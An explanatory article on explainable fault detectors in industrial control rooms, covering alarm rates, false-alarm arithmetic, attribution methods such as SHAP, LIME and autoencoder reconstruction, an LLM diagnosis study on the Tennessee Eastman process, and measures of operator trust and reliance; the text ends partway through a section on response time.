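# Trust in explainable fault detectors in industrial control rooms

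## What happens when a machine-learning fault detector raises an alarm in a control room?

A fault detector is a program that uses sensor data or images to decide whether equipment or a product is faulty. Chemical plants, power stations, paper mills and large buildings have run simple ones for decades. Newer detectors learn from recorded data what particular faults or normal operation look like. Many of their models are too complicated for anyone to read, so developers have begun to display an explanation with the alarm that gives the reason for it, such as which sensors most influenced the result. They hope that people who can see the reason will make better use of the warning. Whether people do depends a good deal on who they are and what else is happening when the alarm comes in.

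### The room and the shift

A control-room operator runs a plant, or a large part of one, without seeing it. The screens show schematic pictures of tanks, columns and pumps with live readings, along with trend charts and a list of current alarms. *XAI for Operations in the Process Industry* (Kotriwala, Kloepper and colleagues, 2021) reports that many plants have several hundred signals available, spread over several such pictures. (XAI is short for explainable AI, and most of these researchers work for the automation company ABB.) Many plants run day and night, and some respond very slowly. In a pulp digester, the vessel that cooks wood chips into pulp, an adjustment can take hours to show, according to *Human-Centered Explainable AI for Process Industries*, a guidebook from the EXPLAIN Project, a three-year European project that designed explanations with industrial partners. An operator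 there cannot simply try something and see whether it helps.

For most of a shift, automatic controllers hold temperatures, pressures and flows where they should be while the operator watches. Kotriwala and colleagues point out that plant automation does most when production is stable and offers very little support during start-ups, shutdowns and upsets. *Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) describes the same problem for operators, who lose touch with the process during long periods of monitoring and then suddenly become indispensable when an alarm sounds.

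The alarm system often makes this worse. The safety centre of the Institution of Chemical Engineers recommends an average of about one alarm per ten minutes at each operator's console, in *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021). The reasoning is that an operator needs roughly ten minutes to assess a problem, correct it and watch the reading turn round. More than ten alarms in ten minutes counts as an alarm flood. Real rooms have often missed the target even on quiet days: when an industry consortium studied 37 consoles in refineries and petrochemical plants, only about a third met it in normal operation, as *Achieving Effective Alarm System Performance* (2005) reports. That figure is two decades old. The worst cases are far from quiet days. Before the explosion and fires at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, in July 1994, staff faced a barrage of alarms for five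 hours, according to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, in *Why is alarm management an issue?*

The control-room operator works with other staff. Field operators walk the plant, open valves by hand and inspect equipment such as pumps in person. Maintenance engineers plan repairs, and process engineers look for losses of quality or efficiency over longer periods. Amazu and colleagues included this division of work in one of the scenarios they ran on a simulated formaldehyde plant. Their 92 participants, mostly master's students in chemical engineering, each played the control-room operator. In this scenario, a cooling-water fault threatened to overheat the reactor, and only a field operator could repair it. The participant had to keep the reactor running safely until the eighteenth minute, by which time the experimenters assumed the repair would be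 complete.

These people also differ in how well they can check a detector. Kotriwala and colleagues, drawing on their own industrial projects, say that maintenance engineers have both the time and the expertise to judge a prediction. Plant operators must respond quickly, and their expertise depends heavily on how long they have worked at that plant. Operators may therefore have to act on an alarm first, even though they have the least time to question it.

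### Fixed limits and learned detectors

A traditional alarm compares one reading with one limit. It might sound when a pressure rises above 1.3 bar and clear only when the pressure falls below 1.2 bar. This gap, called a deadband or hysteresis, stops the alarm from switching on and off while the reading hovers near the limit. Much of the alarm's appeal is that everyone in the control room knows what it means.

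A controller can hide a fault from an alarm on the variable it controls. In a distillation column, which separates liquids by boiling them, a water-cooled condenser at the top turns vapour back into liquid. Deposits build up in the condenser and make it cool less well. *OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026) describes a simulated plant built for testing responses to faults, in which the heat the condenser can remove is proportional to the opening of the cooling-water valve multiplied by the condenser's effectiveness. Suppose a controller holds the column's pressure steady by moving that valve. If effectiveness drops by 30%, the controller can compensate by opening the valve from 60% to about 86%. The pressure doesn't change, so the pressure alarm stays silent until the valve is fully open and can't compensate for any further loss.

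A learned detector can use the valve position, pressure, feed rate and temperatures together to flag a valve opening that is too wide for the current load.

To build a classifier, engineers label data from known episodes as "fouled condenser", "stuck valve" or "normal", then train a model to assign one of those labels to new data. The classifier is therefore meant to identify which fault is present, known as fault diagnosis, as well as detect that there is one. A fault that was not in the training examples has no label, so the classifier will label it as a different fault or as normal.

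An anomaly detector learns only from normal operation and measures how far new data departs from it. Principal component analysis, a long-established method, finds the few patterns in which the sensors usually rise and fall together. The detector raises an alarm when the readings stray too far along those patterns or break away from them. It can catch faults that nobody has seen before, but it does not name them, and it may react just as strongly to a new recipe or a freshly overhauled pump. Plants still have a practical reason to choose this kind of detector, since it needs no labelled historical faults. The EXPLAIN Project lists the scarcity of such faults among the main difficulties in building detectors for plants.

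Both kinds usually produce a score and raise an alarm when it exceeds a cut-off. With a lower cut-off, the detector misses fewer faults but raises more false alarms, which are alarms when no fault is present. A higher cut-off has the opposite effect. Someone has to choose the cut-off, and the operator has to deal with the resulting missed faults and false alarms.

### One alarm, from sensor to decision

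Suppose an anomaly detector is monitoring the fouled condenser. Every few seconds, the sensors send readings to the control system. Software groups the most recent readings into a time window, and the detector computes a score from them. When the score passes the cut-off, a line appears in the alarm list with a time and a priority, and a buzzer sounds. The operator acknowledges the alarm, which silences the buzzer but leaves the line on the screen until the condition clears.

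The operator then has to decide whether to trust the alarm and how to respond. She can accept it as true and treat the column as faulty. She can investigate by opening the column's display, comparing the valve's position with last week's, or asking a field operator to read the gauge on the pipe. She can dismiss it, perhaps by shelving it, which hides it for a limited time. Or she can act on the process at once, for example by cutting the feed.

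An operator who accepts the alarm must still decide how to respond. Vyas and Mercangöz stress that, even with a correct diagnosis, the right action depends on the state of the process, the equipment available and what the operator has authority to change. Sometimes there is no good option. In four of their simulated scenarios, all involving a loss of condenser cooling, none of the single interventions they evaluated could keep the plant running.

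Under HSE's principles, every alarm should have a defined response, and the operator should have time to carry it out before the situation escalates. A high-pressure alarm can meet that standard, but an anomaly alarm that only indicates something unusual about a column has no defined response except to go and look. Developers want explanations to fill this gap. In the EXPLAIN Project's trials of a dashboard, power-plant operators gave their highest helpfulness rating to the feature showing which signals an anomaly came from, since it would help a field operator find the fault. The rating reflects their opinion of the design, not a measured reduction in repair time.

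The detector sends its output to a person, who can overrule it and who answers for the result. It has no control over the valves. This arrangement, called "human in the loop", is usual for machine learning in process plants, according to Kotriwala and colleagues. The power-plant operators in the EXPLAIN trials also wanted the AI to alert them and leave the judgement to them. In building operation, facility managers bear legal responsibility, as Zech, Hammes and colleagues (2026) note in *Software Engineering for AI-driven Building Operation*, drawing on their experience on two projects. A separate safety system shuts equipment down when a dangerous limit is reached, without waiting for anybody to act.

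The operator's role could change. Vyas and Mercangöz let agents built on large language models choose the operator's actions in a simulated plant. Without intervention, 18 of 20 fault scenarios ended in a plant stop. When a validation step checked the agents' proposals, three of the four models tested reduced the number of stops to between 5 and 8. The plant was hypothetical and there were no human operators for comparison, but the results suggest that keeping an operator in the loop is more a design decision than a technical necessity.

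### Trust, reliance and acceptance

People use "trust" to mean several different things, and the evidence on explanations is hard to interpret without separating them. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), the standard source, reviews research on how people work with automatic systems. It defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that a human or machine will help a person achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is behaviour, meaning what the person does with the system's output.

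In the condenser example, the operator trusts the detector, meaning that she thinks it is usually correct about this column. She relies on it when she cuts the feed because of its alarm. If the condenser was clean and a drifting sensor had set off the alarm, she has over-relied, meaning that she followed the detector when it was wrong. If the condenser was fouled and she dismissed the alarm, she has under-relied. Acceptance develops more slowly and is the willingness of the operators and their company to keep using the detector at all. Zech and colleagues link acceptance to trust, saying that operators who do not trust a system will disable it.

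An operator may follow a detector she distrusts because the site's procedure requires her to, or ignore one she trusts because twelve other alarms arrived in the same ten minutes. According to Lee and See, trust guides reliance but does not fully determine it, because workload, lack of time, self-confidence and the effort involved also affect reliance. Higher trust scores on a questionnaire therefore do not show that operators make better decisions. This limits what we can learn from the existing research, since a systematic review, *Unpacking Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Industries* (Bach, Kristiansen and colleagues, 2023), found that studies most often use subjective measures such as trust and attitudes.

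The aim of appropriate reliance also comes from Lee and See. In a control room, it means following the detector when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. Their review opens with examples of too much trust and too little. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automatic controllers and lost the benefit of them. Lee and See want trust to match what the automation can do, which they call calibration. They also want trust to be specific to particular functions rather than uniform across the whole system. An operator might reasonably believe a detector about pumps but doubt it about condensers.

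### Why most of the alarms can be false

Even a good detector puts operators in a difficult position when faults are rare. In a hypothetical example, 10 of 1,000 time windows contain a fault. The detector catches 95% of the faults and wrongly flags 2% of the normal windows.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault present | 9.5 | 0.5 | 10 |
| No fault | 19.8 | 970.2 | 990 |
| All windows | 29.3 | 970.7 | 1,000 |

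Of the 29.3 expected alarms, 9.5 are real, or about 32%. Most are false because the 2% false-alarm rate applies to 990 normal windows, while the 95% detection rate applies to only 10 faulty ones. In general, if a share *p* of windows contain a fault, and the detector catches a share *s* of those and wrongly flags a share *f* of the rest, the proportion of alarms that are real is *sp* / (*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*)). This proportion falls quickly as faults become rarer. With one fault in 1,000 windows, fewer than 5% of alarms are real. For nine in ten alarms to be real at the original fault rate, the detector would have to wrongly flag only about 0.1% of normal windows, roughly a twentieth as many as before.

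An operator who accepts every alarm answers about 20 false ones. Each may require a field operator's trip or an unnecessary cut in production, and answering it takes attention away from the rest of the plant. An operator who dismisses every alarm is right two times out of three, which probably makes the habit feel reasonable, but she misses nearly every fault that the detector found. If ignoring a real fault does more than about twice as much harm as answering a false alarm, dismissing every alarm is the worse policy. In a chemical plant, it will often do far more harm than that. But operators don't keep accepting every alarm. The Institution of Chemical Engineers' safety centre warns that when an alarm system performs poorly in stable running, operators stop believing its alarms and get into the habit of ignoring them.

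Numbers of detectors matter too. If each window lasts a minute, this detector raises an alarm about every 34 minutes, which a console can absorb. Ten like it would raise almost three alarms every ten minutes, and the safety centre rates anything above two as poor. (Real false alarms also tend to come in clusters, because one drifting sensor can spoil window after window. That is irritating, though it does give an experienced operator a pattern to recognise.)

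The operator therefore needs a way to tell the 9.5 true alarms from the 19.8 false ones. An explanation may help her do this, or it may only make every alarm more convincing. Suppose that without explanations she follows 60% of both true and false alarms, or 5.7 true and 11.9 false. If one explanation persuades her to follow 90% of all alarms, she follows 8.6 true and 17.8 false. If another leads her to follow 90% of the true alarms but only 20% of the false, she follows 8.6 true and 4.0 false. She catches the same number of faults with either explanation, but the second is plainly better because she follows fewer false alarms. Yet it lowers her overall reliance on the detector by more than a quarter, while the first raises it by half.

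## How are explanations of fault alarms produced, and what can they get wrong?

An explanation can help an operator tell true alarms from false ones only if it contains information that differs between the two. Its content depends on how software produces it. Usually, a second program runs after the alarm, feeding altered readings to the detector or examining the detector's errors, and presents the result as a chart or a few sentences. Researchers have mostly tested these programs by calculation, using simulated plants, laboratory rigs and recorded data. These tests can show whether an explanation is correct, but because they don't involve operators, they can't show how people use it.

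### Dividing the output among the sensors

Feature attribution scores how much each sensor contributed to the detector's output. SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) calculates these scores using Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players.

Suppose a classifier uses condenser temperature and compressor power to detect faults in a chiller, the machine that cools water for a building's air conditioning. The average fault probability it predicts is 0.10 with neither reading known, 0.50 with only the temperature, 0.20 with only the power and 0.90 with both. Together the readings raise the probability by 0.80. SHAP divides this rise between them by adding the readings one at a time, in every possible order, and averaging how much each one changes the probability.

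| Order | Rise from temperature | Rise from power |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature, then power | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Power, then temperature | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Average | 0.55 | 0.25 |

For *n* sensors, the share of sensor *i* is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here S is a group of sensors that leaves out *i*, |S| is the number of sensors in it, and v(S) is the detector's average output when only those readings are known. The sum runs over all such groups. The shares always add up to the full rise. *Explainability and Transparency of Classifiers for Air-Handling Unit Faults* (Meas, Machlev and colleagues, 2022), which applied SHAP to data from a shopping mall, calls this property local accuracy.

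The temperature adds 0.40 on its own but 0.70 once the power is known, so the detector is responding partly to the combination of the two. An engineer might want to know this, but a chart of the averages, with bars of 0.55 and 0.25, doesn't show it.

A plant with 51 signals has more than two quadrillion possible groups of signals, so software uses shortcuts. KernelSHAP tries a sample of the groups, while TreeSHAP uses the structure of detectors built from decision trees.

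Deciding what "not known" should mean is harder. Most detectors can't run with a gap in their input, so the software fills the gap with recorded values from other times and averages the outputs. It may combine today's high condenser temperature with the compressor power from a winter night, a state this chiller has never been in. The detector's training data included no such states, so its output for them may be arbitrary. Developers can instead fill the gap with values from times when the other readings were similar. But then the explanation can attribute part of the alarm to a power reading that the detector ignores, because that reading helps to predict the temperature.

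LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) measures how the detector's output changes close to the current readings. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Techniques for Accurate Fault Detection and Diagnosis* (Maged, Haridy and Shen, 2024) describes the steps. The software makes many slightly altered copies of the readings and runs the detector on each. It then fits a simple model, typically a weighted sum, to the results and reads off the weights. Copies closer to the original readings count more in the fit. A copy at distance *d* has importance exp(−*d*²/σ²), where the developer chooses the width σ. A copy at distance σ counts 37% as much as the original, and one at 2σ counts less than 2% as much.

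For the chiller, the weights might show that the fault probability rises by 0.04 for each extra degree of condenser temperature and by 0.01 for each extra kilowatt of power. These are slopes around the readings that triggered the alarm, and they don't explain how the probability became so high. If the probability is already so close to 1 that small changes in the readings hardly move it, all the weights come out close to zero.

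LIME's altered copies are random, so two runs on the same alarm can also give different weights. *Why do explanations fail?* (Bove, Laugel and colleagues, 2024) describes this kind of instability and adds that LIME and SHAP can disagree even when both are faithful, because they rest on different assumptions.

### Comparing the plant with a reconstruction

Anomaly detectors allow a more direct method. An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses the readings into a few numbers and then rebuilds the readings from those numbers. Engineers train it on normal operation, so it rebuilds normal readings well and unusual ones badly. The total error is the anomaly score, and each signal's part of that error is its contribution to the score.

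*ABIGX* (Zhuo, Qian and colleagues, 2023) gives the usual formula, which squares the difference between a reading and its reconstruction. Suppose three signals have errors of 3, 2 and 1, each measured in units of that signal's normal spread. The squares are 9, 4 and 1, so the signals' shares of the total are 64%, 29% and 7%. Without squaring, they would be 50%, 33% and 17%. Squaring makes the leading signal look more dominant, and an operator cannot tell from the chart whether the developer squared the errors.

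The screen can also show the reconstruction as the "expected" trend next to the real one. *XAI for Anomaly Analysis by Power Plant Operators*, by Dix, Koltermann and colleagues, does this on a power-plant dashboard. This requires no extra computation, but the network calculates the expected trend from the current readings, including the faulty ones, so it isn't an independent forecast of how a healthy plant would behave.

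For the same reason, one bad sensor can raise the shares of healthy ones. For example, suppose three temperature sensors normally move together and should all read 0. The simplest compression replaces all three readings with their average.

| Readings | Reconstruction | Errors | Squared shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 0, 0 (one faulty sensor) | 1, 1, 1 | 2, −1, −1 | 67%, 17%, 17% |
| 3, 3, 0 (two faulty sensors) | 2, 2, 2 | 1, 1, −2 | 17%, 17%, 67% |

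With one faulty sensor, a third of the responsibility goes to healthy ones. With two, the only healthy sensor tops the chart.

Engineers call it smearing when a fault in one sensor raises the contributions assigned to others. *Contribution plots for Statistical Process Control* (Van den Kerkhof, Vanlaer and colleagues, 2013) measured smearing in principal component analysis, using simulated data from six sensors. When two sensors failed together, the sensors' shares of the squared error identified the right pair in at most 7% of cases. Choosing the readings furthest from their averages worked better, although other contribution formulas beat that method when a single sensor had a small fault. The paper advises using contributions only where engineers can give the underlying patterns a sound physical meaning. Autoencoders can also smear faults because they too compress and reconstruct the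 readings.

ARCANA, a method first developed for wind turbines, tries to avoid this problem by searching for a small set of corrections to the readings that would let the autoencoder reconstruct them well. The size of each correction is that sensor's contribution. *Explainable Predictive Maintenance* (2024), a survey, reports that ARCANA found relevant turbine sensors that reconstruction error alone had missed. In the example with one faulty sensor, lowering its reading by 3 is enough, so ARCANA can give that sensor the full share. With two faulty sensors, however, the smallest correction is to raise the healthy sensor's reading, so ARCANA can give the full share to the wrong sensor.

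*Explaining Anomalies Detected by Autoencoders Using SHAP* (2019) instead proposes finding the signals with the largest reconstruction errors, then using SHAP to identify which inputs caused each error. Even with an accurate list of signals, the operator must still decide which machine to inspect. *Autoencoder based Anomaly Detection and Explained Fault Localization in Industrial Cooling Systems* (2022) adds a look-up table that links the affected signals to a subsystem.

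### Counterfactuals, past cases and alarm logs

A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change in the readings that would have prevented the alarm. For the fouled condenser, it might be that the alarm would not have occurred if the cooling-water valve had been 65% open instead of 86% at the current load. This is easy to read but a poor instruction, because closing the valve to 65% would raise the column's pressure without removing the deposits.

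Zhuo and colleagues prove that a standard way of finding such corrections solves the same problem as a sparse adversarial attack, in which someone alters a few inputs to fool a model. The calculation does not distinguish a return to normal operation from a change that only hides the fault.

Case-based explanations show earlier alarms that resemble the present one. Dix and colleagues group anomalies that have similar lists of per-signal errors. If the last similar anomaly came from a clogged coal mill, the operator has a good first guess at the cause. This works only if somebody recorded the earlier cause, and two different faults may produce similar errors.

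The same dashboard lists the conventional alarms that sounded during the anomaly, which saves the operator from searching for them. But the alarms are matched to the anomaly only by time, so during an alarm flood the list would include many unrelated ones.

Software can also put the explanation into words. The simplest way is to use a template with rules that, for example, turn a score above the 75th percentile into "very high". Template text adds no new claims about the plant, whereas a large language model can propose a cause.

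### FaultExplainer

*FaultExplainer* (Khan, Nahar and colleagues, 2024) combines a conventional detector with a language model. It uses the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant that has been a benchmark since the 1990s. The plant has five main units, including a reactor and a condenser, with 41 measured variables and 12 that the controllers adjust.

A detector using principal component analysis raises an alarm after six consecutive values above its limit. The software picks the six variables that contributed most to the alarm and sends a language model their percentage changes, together with a written description of the plant. The model returns three possible causes and describes how each would have spread through the process.

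Khan and colleagues tried 15 faults with known causes, and the detector missed four. They asked two OpenAI models to explain the other 11 in two scenarios. In one, the prompt listed all 15 causes, as if each fault had occurred at the plant before. In the other, the prompt omitted the list to simulate a new fault. They counted an answer as correct if any of its three proposed causes was the true one. When the prompt included the list, they also accepted a cause that could not be distinguished from the true one using the six variables.

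| Correct answers, out of 11 | GPT-4o | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|
| With the list, among the three causes | 7 | 9 |
| With the list, first cause only | 4 | 5 |
| Without the list, among the three causes | 8 | 8 |

The middle row matters to an operator who has time to act on only one suggestion. In the last row, a cause only had to be related to the true one, and this looser standard may be why GPT-4o did better without the list.

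With the list, both models failed on Fault 5, a change in the temperature of the condenser's cooling water, and on Fault 10, random variation in the temperature of a feed. In Fault 10, the flow of a different feed had risen by 44%, and the steam flow to the stripper, a unit that cleans up the product, had risen by 10%. o1-preview's preferred explanation was a slow decline in the chemical reaction, perhaps from a worn-out catalyst. This explanation was wrong, even though it accounted for all six variables. Without the list, both models failed again on Fault 10 and also on Fault 13, which was a slow drift in the reaction. For Fault 13, o1-preview proposed a reduced supply of one ingredient, which again accounted for all six variables.

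Both models date from 2024. Current models reason far better, but they would still receive the same six variables. Khan and colleagues partly blame the errors on that selection, which missed the variables most closely tied to the true cause.

### Four ways to be wrong

An operator may find an explanation unhelpful because of any of four problems, each of which needs a different remedy. The fouled condenser can illustrate all four.

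| Problem | Example |
|---|---|
| The detector is wrong | The condenser is clean. A new recipe needs more cooling, and the chart correctly shows that the wide valve opening set off the alarm. |
| The explanation misreports the detector | The valve opening set off the alarm, but the chart gives the largest share to the feed rate. |
| The explanation points to a symptom | The chart correctly gives the largest share to the valve, which is only compensating for the deposits. |
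| The explanation is unreadable | The chart is correct but consists of thousands of coloured points on a raw signal. |

A faithful explanation can reveal that a detector is wrong, though improving the explanation won't correct the detector. *Enabling Predictive Maintenance in District Heating Substations* (2025) tested autoencoders on service records from the units that pass heat from a city network into buildings. One version accounted for the day of the year but often had too little training data to cover the seasons. It frequently failed to reconstruct the outdoor temperature, and some of its alarms were probably responses to the arrival of spring. An operator who saw "outdoor temperature" at the top of the explanation chart would have good reason to doubt such an alarm.

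The same heating records include a clear case in which the explanation pointed to symptoms instead of the fault. A charging pump malfunctioned and could not deliver enough flow, so hot water reached a storage tank very slowly. ARCANA assigned 55% of the responsibility to the temperature at the top of the tank, 15% to a control-valve setting and 12% to a flow. The tank really was cold, and the valve was probably opening to make up for the weak pump. In another case, ARCANA did identify the cause. Someone had left a hot-water controller in night mode, and the highest share went to the temperature setting, which had dropped to 10 °C. The difference is that the records included a signal for the setting but showed the pump's condition only through its effects.

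Misreporting is harder to spot, because the operator can't see what drove the detector. Researchers can look for it in cases where they know the true cause. In *Conditional Attribution for Root Cause Analysis in Time-Series Anomaly Detection*, Mishra, Patil and colleagues (2026) used recordings from a water-treatment test plant with 51 sensors and actuators and 41 staged attacks. Their detector caught 90% of the anomalies, and 95% of what it flagged was anomalous. But KernelSHAP's three top-ranked signals included, on average, only 5.5% of the root-cause signals, while three signals drawn at random would include about 5.9%.

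Mishra and colleagues' own method compares the anomaly with the three most similar stretches of normal operation, which avoids most of the impossible combinations described above. It reached 53.7%. A low score could also mean that the detector was responding to symptoms further down the plant, but both methods were tested with the same detector, so much of the gap between them must come from the method of explanation. Even the better method missed nearly half of the root causes, so an operator who sends someone only to the top three signals would often send them to the wrong place.

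An explanation of vibration data can be correct and still be useless. In *Does Your Model Think Like an Engineer?*, Decker, Lebacher and Tresp (2023) trained neural networks to detect damaged bearings from recordings of 16,000 points each. Attributions on the raw signal were a scatter of coloured points in which they could find no pattern. They then recalculated the attributions for the envelope spectrum, a frequency chart that engineers already use, where a crack in the outer ring produces a peak at the rate at which the balls hit it. One network detected a real fault mainly from that peak, as an engineer would. Another missed the fault, and its attributions fell on unrelated peaks.

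Changing the chart did not alter the networks, but it gave some indication of which to trust. The network whose attributions best matched engineering practice caught 96% of realistic faults, compared with 64% for the worst. Decker and colleagues did not test whether engineers could read the new charts more easily.

### Why a convincing explanation need not be faithful

People tend to judge an explanation by whether it fits what they know about the plant, but its faithfulness depends on the detector. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) defines faithfulness as reporting what the model actually does, rather than what a human would do with the same input. If the explanation of a chiller alarm lists condenser temperature first, an engineer will probably accept it because she would have looked there herself. She would accept the same explanation just as readily if the detector had responded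 to the hour of the day.

o1-preview's answer on Fault 10 was convincing in this way, and it wasn't a report on the detector at all. The statistical calculation supplied six variables, and the language model composed a story about the plant that would account for them. A better story might have been the right diagnosis, but it still wouldn't have described how the detector reached its result.

Developers usually test faithfulness by removing the readings with the largest shares and checking whether the detector's output changes more than it does after random removals. *How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?* (2026) did this for 30 series of sales figures. The attributions clearly beat random order on average, but in the removal test the variation between series was about as large as the average effect. Sales figures are very different from process data, but in a control room,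 too, a method that is faithful on average may still be wrong about a particular alarm.

The result also depends on what replaces the removed readings, so *GRAIL* (2026) scores each method twice, once with neutral values and once with realistic ones. Its two industrial-sensor datasets have no labels showing which part of a signal mattered. *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?* (2025) avoids this problem by generating artificial series in which the important parts are known, but these series do not come from real plants.

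Passing the removal test doesn't prove that a highly ranked sensor has anything to do with the fault. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) show why with a simple model in *Explainable AI needs formal notions of explanation correctness*. Their model can be applied to the condenser, where the valve opening depends on both the fouling and the load on the column. To estimate the fouling, a good detector has to subtract the effect of the load, even though the load by itself doesn't indicate fouling. SHAP and LIME will both attribute part of the detector's output to the load. Removing the load makes the detector worse, so the removal test counts that attribution as faithful, which is correct in the sense that the detector does use the load. But an operator who sees "feed rate" high on the chart may send someone to inspect a feed pump that is working perfectly.

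## How can researchers tell justified reliance from over-reliance?

Suppose a chart with "feed rate" at the top persuades an operator to act on a condenser alarm. Her reliance was justified if the condenser is fouled, even though the chart was misleading, but it was over-reliance if the condenser is clean. Her behaviour looks the same in both cases, so researchers need to know whether the alarm was correct and, ideally, what she would have decided without it. Few measures in common use capture all of this. The common measures have mostly been used in online experiments where members of the public judged things like hotel reviews or loan applications, so that experience is a better guide to designing a study than to how operators behave.

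### Ratings of trust and satisfaction

To measure trust, researchers usually ask people how strongly they agree with statements about the system. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) used four such statements, including "I think I can trust the AI", in an experiment with 200 online workers. Participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, saw a classifier's verdict and could then change their answer. Half also saw the words that had most influenced the verdict, highlighted by the explanation method LIME.

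Average trust on the questionnaire was 4.45 out of 7 without the highlighting and 4.40 with it, so the questionnaire alone would have missed a change in behaviour. When participants had started with a wrong answer and received correct advice, they switched 39% of the time with the highlighting and 30% without it, a difference on the border of statistical significance.

In an experiment reported in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who rated their own reliance on the AI more highly were more likely to follow its advice. The correlation was 0.425, so the ratings accounted for about 18% of the variation in how often people followed the advice. People who used the AI's explanations in their decisions gave higher ratings, while those who used the underlying evidence tended to give lower ones, so a low rating may come from someone who is checking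 carefully.

A high trust score doesn't prove success either, because the right level of trust depends on the detector. In the earlier example of a detector watching for rare faults, about 32% of the alarms were real. If operators rated their trust in that detector six out of seven, its developers should be concerned, and an explanation that lowered the rating might be working as intended. Researchers would learn more by asking operators what share of the alarms they think are real and comparing their answers with the maintenance records. This would test calibration in Lee and See's sense.

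Some researchers use "reliance" for participants' own ratings. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) compared a dashboard with a chatbot for industrial tasks and measured "intended reliance", or how willing participants said they were to rely on the system for later decisions. This is closer to acceptance than to reliance as behaviour.

Satisfaction ratings measure what operators think of an explanation, such as whether it is clear or useful. They can show a developer early on that operators find a chart unreadable, but they can't show that the chart is faithful. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (Zhang, An and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes trust in an explanation from trust in the system it explains. For example, an operator may trust a chart completely and conclude from it that the alarm is false.

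### Agreement, switching and accuracy

Agreement is the share of an operator's final decisions that match the detector's output. Researchers can often get it from a plant's existing records, but *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) points out that it includes cases where the operator would have reached the same decision anyway.

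To remove those cases, researchers can ask for a judgement before showing the advice and count how often people switch. If the answer is a number, they can measure how far people move towards the advice:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

Suppose an operator expects a condenser to last another 10 days, the model predicts 20, and she revises her estimate to 15. The weight of advice is 0.5 because she moved halfway towards the model's prediction. This shows that the advice influenced her, but not whether she should have changed her estimate.

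Decision accuracy measures how often the operator's decisions are correct. Schemmer and colleagues count reliance as appropriate only if the person and the AI together do better than either would alone. An operator working with an excellent detector could improve a great deal and still not meet this standard, if the two together did no better than the detector alone.

People can also make more correct decisions without judging advice any better, simply by following it more often when most of it is right. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the share of cases in which people either followed right advice or overrode wrong advice, by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But participants overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7%) as without them (40.0%), and there was no evidence that explanations helped them tell right advice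 from wrong.

### Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance

*Should I Follow AI-based Advice?* (2022) introduced two measures that separate these effects, and Schemmer and colleagues defined them formally a year later. Both measures use only cases where the person's first judgement differs from the advice.

- **Relative AI reliance** is the share of cases with a wrong first judgement and correct advice in which the person switches to the advice.
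- **Relative self-reliance** is the share of cases with a correct first judgement and wrong advice in which the person holds firm.

Suppose an operator disagrees with a fault detector in 20 cases, and the detector is right in 12 and wrong in 8. The table gives hypothetical results for the same cases with and without explanations.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Detector right, operator switches | 9 of 12 | 11 of 12 |
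| Detector wrong, operator holds firm | 4 of 8 | 2 of 8 |
| Relative AI reliance | 75% | 92% |
| Relative self-reliance | 50% | 25% |
| Final decisions that agree with the detector | 13 | 17 |
| Correct final decisions | 13 | 13 |

With the explanations, the operator accepts two more correct outputs and two more wrong ones. Agreement therefore rises from 13 to 17, which a developer might report as a success. Accuracy stays at 13, which might wrongly suggest that the explanations had no effect.

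*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) argues that researchers should separate how often people follow advice from how well they choose when to follow it. In this example, a simple check is to compare the operator with someone who follows the detector equally often but picks the cases at random. Without explanations, she follows it in 13 of the 20 cases. Picking 13 at random would give 10.6 correct decisions on average, and she makes 2.4 more than that. With explanations, she follows it in 17 cases. Picking 17 at random would give 11.4, and she makes only 1.6 more. The explanations have made her more willing to follow the detector but slightly worse at choosing when to do so.

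*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found a similar pattern in a real experiment. Explanations that included examples raised relative AI reliance compared with feature-only explanations, but lowered relative self-reliance compared with no explanation. The size of both effects is very uncertain. The estimated fall in self-reliance ranged from 1.0% to 24.6%.

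The operator's change in behaviour is worthwhile only if the detector is right often enough when she disagrees with it. If it were right in 18 of the 20 cases and her two rates stayed the same, she would make 14.5 correct decisions on average without explanations and 17 with them. If it were right in only 6, explanations would reduce her correct decisions from 11.5 to 9. The two totals in the table are equal because the detector is right in 60% of the cases there, which is the break-even point. These calculations treat all errors as equally serious, which they seldom are in a plant.

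Researchers also define over-reliance in different ways. The operator's relative self-reliance of 25% means that she over-relied in 75% of the cases where she was right and the detector was wrong. Some researchers divide by all disagreements instead, which would give 6 out of 20, or 30%. Readers can't compare rates from two studies without knowing which denominator each used.

The two measures leave out every case in which the operator and the detector agree from the start. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) explains that nobody can tell in these cases whether the person relied on the AI or on their own judgement. But they include cases in which both are wrong, which may be the most dangerous in a plant.

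Asking the operator for a judgement first is also somewhat artificial, since in a control room she often looks at the condenser only because of the alarm. A researcher can show her the trends without the alarm and ask what she thinks, but that makes her examine evidence she might not have examined on a busy shift.

### Response time, eye movements and forward simulation

Response time itself matters when a process is heading towards a shutdown, but it is harder to use as evidence of careful thought. An operator who accepts an alarm in four seconds may have recognised a familiar fault or checked nothing, and one who takes a minute may be investigating or struggling with the chart.

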